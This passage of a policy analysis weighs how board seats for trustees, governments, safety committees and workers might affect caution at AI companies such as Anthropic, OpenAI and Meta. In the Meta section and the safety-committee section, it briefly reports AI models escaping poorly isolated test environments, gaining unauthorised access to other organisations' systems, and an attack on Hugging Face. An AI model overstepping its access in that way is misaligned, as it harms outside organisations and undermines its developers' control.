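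The trustees' independence is also in question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees own no stake in the company, but one who hopes for a job there has a reason to avoid upsetting its managers. There is no sign that such a hope affected anything Cuéllar did. The US Treasury's bank appointees raise a similar question, since many kept their seats after the banks became free to dismiss them.

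### Who decided to delay training?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

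Safety-minded directors are supposed to encourage decisions like this one, because the company gives up time against its competitors to reduce a danger that falls partly on other people. But the public record doesn't connect this decision to them. The announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, begins "We recently decided" and doesn't mention the board, its safety committee or the trust. Lotz and Ortutay attribute the delay to the company and its chief executive.

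The trust or its directors may still have helped. According to Kahn, trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those that involve AI's risks, so the leaders may well have consulted them. The directors may have suggested or approved the delay. Their presence alone may also have made the delay easier, if Amodei knew that a majority of the board would not punish him for losing time.

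It is at least as likely that the executives would have done the same without the trust's directors. Amodei had publicly called for slower AI development in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes careful decisions about pace as part of the reason for founding the company. The founders' 50.1% vote protects him from impatient shareholders even without a trust. A clearer test would be a delay that the trust's directors imposed against the chief executive's wishes, but no such case is known.

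The decision was also hard to predict from Anthropic's formal documents. In late October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down alone, beyond giving outside evaluators access. About a month later, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down alone. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have intended to do more than it cautiously told investors.

The delay's effect on risk is uncertain. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimates differ because Amodei counts how much later one training run begins, while Lifland estimates how much later dangerous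 capabilities will arrive, which also depends on research that Anthropic did not stop.

Neither figure measures the main benefit Anthropic hoped for, better security and alignment when training starts. Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up, delaying the automation of AI research by about two weeks. Again, the public record doesn't show whether any director asked for the wait.

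### Meta, which has no such seats

Meta also builds large AI models, but no trust or foundation chooses its directors. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Meta and Anthropic have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after being accidentally left in test environments without proper isolation. It calls OpenAI's incident the most serious of the three.

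Safety-minded directors didn't prevent this kind of failure at either company that had them. This doesn't show that they make no difference, or that OpenAI's committee made things worse, because companies differ in how capable their models are, how often they test them for hacking and how much they disclose. A company that looks harder for escapes will probably find more of them.

The comparison of delays is even less complete. Kolter's testimony shows that directors delayed models at OpenAI at least twice, and Anthropic has announced a delay without saying who proposed it. To judge whether safety-minded directors make a company more cautious, one would also need to know how often Meta's managers have held back a model without a director asking them to.

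## Proposals for public, worker and safety seats at AI companies

Several proposals would change who sits on AI companies' boards, or who owns and votes the shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company and to vote those shares. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a much smaller stake. A proposal in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology would make a board committee on safety and security compulsory, and bills to put worker directors on the boards of large American companies would reach AI developers too. None of these is in force, so the best available test is how closely each one resembles the seats that made a difference elsewhere. The evidence suggests five questions:

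1. How many seats are there, and are they pivotal? German companies borrowed more and protected more jobs when workers held half the seats, while a third of the seats had no clear effect on borrowing or bankruptcy.
2. Who appoints and removes the directors? Spanish savings banks whose chairs had a political past lent more to property developers.
3. What does the director lose if things go wrong? A worker with one job has more to fear from bankruptcy than an investor with shares in twenty companies.
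4. What information and expertise does the director get? There is no sign that anyone told Boeing's board about the flaw in the 737 MAX before the first crash.
5. Is there a specific power to stop something? Some bank risk officers can stop a deal, and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, without winning a vote of the whole board.

### Half the shares for the public

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI-related sales, including developers of large models and makers of AI chips and advanced robots. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part within 90 days. The think tank American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?* that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government,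 so existing owners' shares would represent half as much of the company.

A fund inside the Treasury would hold the stock, and a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote it. The senator's office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion (press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 and would then have to be reintroduced. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

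The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* requires the commission to put as many people on each board as its shares entitle it to elect. Half the shares can elect very different numbers of directors, so the bill doesn't guarantee the government the "equal representation on each company's board" that Sanders promised in a New York Times article previewing it, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

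At most American companies, the candidate with the most votes wins each contested seat. If every private shareholder voted against the commission's candidates, each contest would end in a tie. But some private shareholders never vote. If the holders of 80% of the private shares voted, the commission would outvote them 50 to 40 and could win every contested seat. The bill could therefore give public directors complete control of some boards and leave others deadlocked.

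The bill is meant to increase public control, but at OpenAI and Anthropic it could weaken the directors who already have a duty to the public. Companies would have to hand over half of each class of shares, and both companies have special classes that carry the right to choose directors. Read literally, the bill would give the commission half the votes that now let OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust appoint safety-minded directors. It has no rule for settling disagreements between the commission and those bodies.

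### Who would choose the public directors

The president would nominate the commissioners from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader for four seats and the House speaker for three, and the Senate would have to approve them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules would protect them much better than the one-year terms of the presidential appointees at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But both leaders who write the lists could belong to the president's party, although they would have to consult senior members of the other party on five of the seats.

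The commission would then choose the directors, whom the bill describes only as "qualified individuals". Commissioners may not own shares in an AI company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years afterwards. These rules would prevent a commissioner from moving from overseeing an AI company to working for it, as one of Anthropic's trustees did in 2026. They would also exclude many people with recent experience of testing advanced models. The bill doesn't apply these restrictions to the directors.

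The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would not guarantee a commissioner with expertise in safety. The senator's own summary says one commissioner would have "AI safety expertise", but the bill calls for experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems, which a sales executive might have. The commission could hire staff, though federal salaries would make it hard to compete with AI companies for researchers.

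The directors would risk little personally by putting the commission's goals ahead of the company's profits, because shareholders could not sue them for it. The goals are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. American Action Forum points out that other directors who went along with them would have the same protection. This would make it easier to vote for a costly delay. But the bill doesn't rank the five goals, so it would equally protect a director who opposed the delay to save jobs.

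The public directors would also have no separate power to stop a dangerous model. They would have to win a board vote, or the commission would have to use its shares. Governments can obtain a narrower power without owning half a company. When the US government approved Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, it required a "golden share", which carries special governance rights (*US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies*, from the news agency IANS, 2026). A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over one kind of decision, such as releasing a model that had failed a safety test.

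### Would a public owner be more careful?

In the earlier example, a filter cost 2 and prevented an accident with an expected cost to outsiders of 10. Shareholders would lose 0.6 on balance if the company bought it. A government that owned half the shares would lose 0.3, but its citizens would avoid about 9 of harm that the company could never pay for. A commission should insist on the filter if it counts both amounts, but vote against it, as a private investor would, if it counts only the value of its shares.

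The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, at first on direct payments to the public, according to the senator's office. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person. If a safety delay reduced the fund's value by 10%, each person would get about $100 less. Voters would notice the smaller payment without knowing which accident the delay had prevented.

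The payments would also create pressure for dividends. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares. If the fund kept all its shares, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends for the public's half to yield $350 billion. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The companies could hardly pay $700 billion in dividends and keep investing at the same rate, so the commission would have to accept smaller payments, sell shares or push for higher profits.

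The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's aims but make a similar objection in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They argue that a government with a large stake in AI companies would want to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI even where it was unsuitable. They write that Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener. They would rather tax the companies and have public institutions build competing models, as Switzerland has done with Apertus.

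Their comparison with American public pension funds is weaker, because those funds have a legal duty to earn money for their members, and the bill deliberately removes that kind of duty from the public directors. The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, which should make lenders slightly less willing to finance risky projects, though Congress could still pay for a rescue in some other way.

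A public owner may also want national advantage. The bill reserves one of the seven commission seats for a representative of "public safety or national security interests", but these interests can conflict. A representative worried about accidents might want to delay a powerful model, while one worried about China might want it sooner.

Sanders replies that the public needs "a significant seat at the table" to protect ordinary people from serious harm, the Associated Press (2026) reports. He also argues that the government can't lose money if AI shares crash, since it won't have paid for them. The government would have no purchase price to lose, but people who relied on the annual payment would still lose income.

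The closest evidence gives him limited support. The directors the US Treasury appointed to rescued banks may have improved management, but they did not clearly make the banks safer. They were a small minority, most were veteran bankers, and they had ordinary duties to shareholders. The commission's directors might have far more votes and a different duty, so their effect could be much larger, in whichever direction the commission preferred.

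### A 5% stake with no seats

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a smaller version in which every leading American AI developer would give 5% of its shares to a public fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, which summarises a Financial Times report. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation. The talks were at an early stage in July, and no other company had said it would join. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

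Altman's idea of public equity doesn't include the board seats that Sanders wants, according to *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026). Without seats, there would be no public director to appoint, inform or give a veto, and none who could cast a deciding vote. The stake should therefore not directly change any board's appetite for risk.

Owning a stake in OpenAI might change the government's own appetite for risk. Days before the talks became public, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of a model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The commerce secretary had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. The government already had more power to stop a release than most directors have, without owning any shares. Axios notes that a stake would give it a vested interest in such decisions. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the government would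 lose about $426 million.

That is a small amount for the US government, but its 2025 investment in Intel, the chipmaker, suggests that even a minority stake can influence officials. The government owns about 10% of Intel and has no board seat. In Patterson and Mallaby's podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Mallaby recounts reports that the commerce secretary called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to consider Intel as a supplier. He thinks OpenAI hopes for similar help. Intel has cut about 15% of its workforce since the government invested, so the stake did not obviously make the company more protective of workers.

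Supporters can reply that a 5% stake is meant to share AI's profits, and would do so without putting politicians in charge of research. A fund run separately from the regulators would also reduce the conflict of interest. Sanders dismisses offers of this size as attempts to "buy off the public". Some investors told Axios that the 5% proposal looked like a publicity stunt.

### Why voluntary structures may drift towards profit

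AI companies can also create safety seats themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic have in different ways. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that such structures tend to drift towards profit. A company that trains large models needs a lot of money and a few highly skilled people, and both can go elsewhere. Whenever it needs more of either, it has a reason to loosen the restraints on it.

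A company that rarely makes concessions to investors can still be likely to lose a safeguard over time. If it negotiates with investors once a year, and each time there is a 10% chance that it permanently gives up an important safeguard, the chance that the safeguard survives is 59% after five years and 35% after ten. This can happen without anyone opposing safety, and each concession may look reasonable at the time.

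The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's offers a related warning about boards that have authority over a company's mission but don't control its assets. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever, which controlled the assets, later sold the Israeli business to a local company that went on selling there.

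*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) concludes that Ben & Jerry's guardians both harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. It argues that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can dismiss that company's guardians because investors want protection from a similar failure. The same provision could also allow mission drift, since investors can remove the guardians when caution becomes expensive.

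Events since 2025 fit the drift argument only partly. OpenAI's restructuring gave its foundation a large financial interest in growth, but state attorneys general obtained the mission-only rule on safety and security, recorded in the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). This suggests that outside enforcement can slow or reverse drift. At Anthropic, the trust gained its majority of board seats as planned, and the company delayed training shortly after its shares began trading.

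### A compulsory safety committee

The drift argument is a good reason to make safety committees compulsory, as the proposal in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology would. Investors can't bargain away a legal requirement, although they can lobby to weaken it. A law would also cover companies such as Meta that haven't created special safety seats.

Congress has required board committees before. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, most large American companies that lacked a fully independent audit committee formed one within a few years. Such rules can therefore change who sits on a committee, but it is much harder to show that they change what companies do. Studies of Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, have reached contradictory conclusions.

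A safety committee's effect would depend on what the law required beyond creating one. In the worldwide study of financial firms during the 2008 crisis, firms with a risk committee did no better than the rest. Results were more encouraging for banks whose risk officers had high status or reported directly to the board. Boeing's safety committee met regularly, but workers still sent out an aircraft with four bolts missing.

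A committee of three on a board of nine can't win a vote alone, so it would need its own power to delay a project. If shareholders elected its members in the ordinary way, they could replace a member who used that power too often. The law could make removal harder, or let a public body approve the members. The law could also require a safety officer to report to the committee without going through the chief executive, and give the committee money for its own staff.

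The committee's power should cover internal tests as well as releases, because the attack on Hugging Face began during internal tests. The committee would therefore need to hear about dangerous tests while they were running.

Even a committee without a veto might help. OpenAI's committee has held up models many times just by asking questions or requesting data. A committee with a clear duty to ask for test results also makes it harder for managers to keep bad news from the board. But a committee can only do this if its members know what to ask, and few people understand advanced AI systems without having worked for or invested in the companies that build them.

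### Worker seats when the workers own shares

Most proposals to give American workers board seats apply to large companies in general. The best known is Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, first introduced in 2018, which would let employees elect at least 40% of the directors at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. On a board of ten, four worker directors would need one ally to block a plan, if a tie counts as a defeat, and two allies to pass one. That is more power than German workers have under the one-third rule but less than they have under parity representation.

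Such directors would know things that outsiders don't. Some OpenAI staff noticed suspicious activity weeks before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A worker director who heard about the activity from colleagues could have raised it at the next board meeting.

It is less clear that worker directors would want to slow the company down. The German results come from companies where most workers depend on their wages and would struggle to find another job if they lost theirs. But many employees of leading AI companies own valuable shares and could quickly find work at a competitor.

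In the example from the theory section, the safe plan was worth 20 to shareholders, and the risky plan was worth either 80 or nothing. The worker's job was worth 10 if the company survived and 2 if it failed. Now suppose the worker also owns a tenth of the shares, and an AI engineer owns the same amount but could get a job worth 9 elsewhere.

| | Safe plan | Risky plan succeeds | Risky plan fails | Risky plan on average |
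|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker without shares | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Worker with a tenth of the shares | 12 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| AI engineer with a tenth of the shares | 12 | 18 | 9 | 13.5 |

The first two should vote for the safe plan and the engineer for the risky one. No ordinary employee owns a tenth of OpenAI, but the engineer's choice depends on how much the shares are worth compared with the job. In the example, the shares are worth 2 under the safe plan, a fifth as much as the job, and the engineer would prefer the risky plan even if they were worth only a little over 0.5. A long-serving employee of a successful AI company may own shares worth many years' pay.

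Shares also weaken the motive to prevent harm to outsiders. The worker without shares gained 0.04 from the filter because an accident would bankrupt the company. Owning a tenth of the shares adds a loss of 0.06, so the worker should then vote against the filter. The engineer has less to lose from bankruptcy and so has a stronger reason to oppose it.

OpenAI's staff had a choice of this kind in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. His dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale in which employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter shows that workers at an AI company can use their power against directors whose duty is to the mission. It doesn't prove that the employees put money first, because many may have acted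 out of loyalty or because they thought the board had handled the matter badly.

Supporters of worker seats can point to employees who have put safety first. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking for protection when they raised concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Very large holdings may also make some employees more cautious, because so much of their wealth depends on one company.

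But people like Kokotajlo might not win an election among the whole workforce. German worker directors seem to have protected the kinds of employees who were represented on the board, and at an AI company most voters might want a higher share price. Letting only the safety researchers elect a director would be a more direct way to get a cautious one, but it would give other directors a reason to discount that person's warnings.

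### When rivals don't slow down

Even a director who succeeds in delaying a model may not reduce the total danger by much, because customers can turn to a competitor. If the delayed model would have caused an expected harm of 10, the reduction is roughly

10 × (1 − share of use that moves to rivals × danger of rivals' models compared with this one)

Expected harm falls by 5 if half of the use moves to equally dangerous models, and by 2 if 80% does. If 80% moves to models 1.5 times as dangerous, expected harm rises by 2. A board seat at the most careful company therefore does less to reduce expected harm than the same seat at a careless one, but careful companies are the most likely to create such seats voluntarily.

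The calculation applies mainly to delays that customers notice. If a director makes the company monitor its internal tests better, few customers will leave, and harm from those tests will fall without shifting to rivals. A delay can also be useful if the company uses the time to protect its models from theft, or if rivals feel less pressure and slow down too.

Laws that cover every American developer reduce the problem. Sanders's bill would give one commission votes at all the large companies, so in principle the commission could slow them down together. But the bill also forbids the commission to vote its shares in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies, which might rule out a joint pause in training. American Action Forum worries instead that directors with the same goals will coordinate anyway and that nobody will be able to enforce the ban.

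The bill would not cover foreign companies. Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News expect it to put American developers at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. Although the bill is meant to keep companies from escaping its rules by moving their headquarters, customers could still use foreign models. A commission worried about national advantage might treat that as a reason not to slow development at all.

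### The proposals against the evidence

"Confidence" in the table refers to the expected direction, if the proposal took effect.

| Proposal | Closest evidence | Expected direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% public stake, voted by a commission | Treasury appointees at rescued banks; political chairs at Spanish savings banks | Less external harm if the commission puts safety first, more if it puts payouts or national advantage first | Very low |
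| 5% government stake without seats | The US government's stake in Intel | No direct change in boards' decisions; possibly more lenient regulation | High for boards, low for regulation |
| Compulsory safety committee without its own staff or power to halt work | Boeing's safety committee; bank risk committees | Little change, perhaps slightly less external harm | Low to moderate |
| Compulsory safety committee with staff, direct reports and power to halt work | Bank risk officers with real authority; OpenAI's safety committee | Less external harm, partly offset if rivals are not covered | Low to moderate |
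| Worker directors at AI companies | German parity representation, but with workers who own few shares | Less caution than in Germany, and possibly more project risk; better information for the board | Low |
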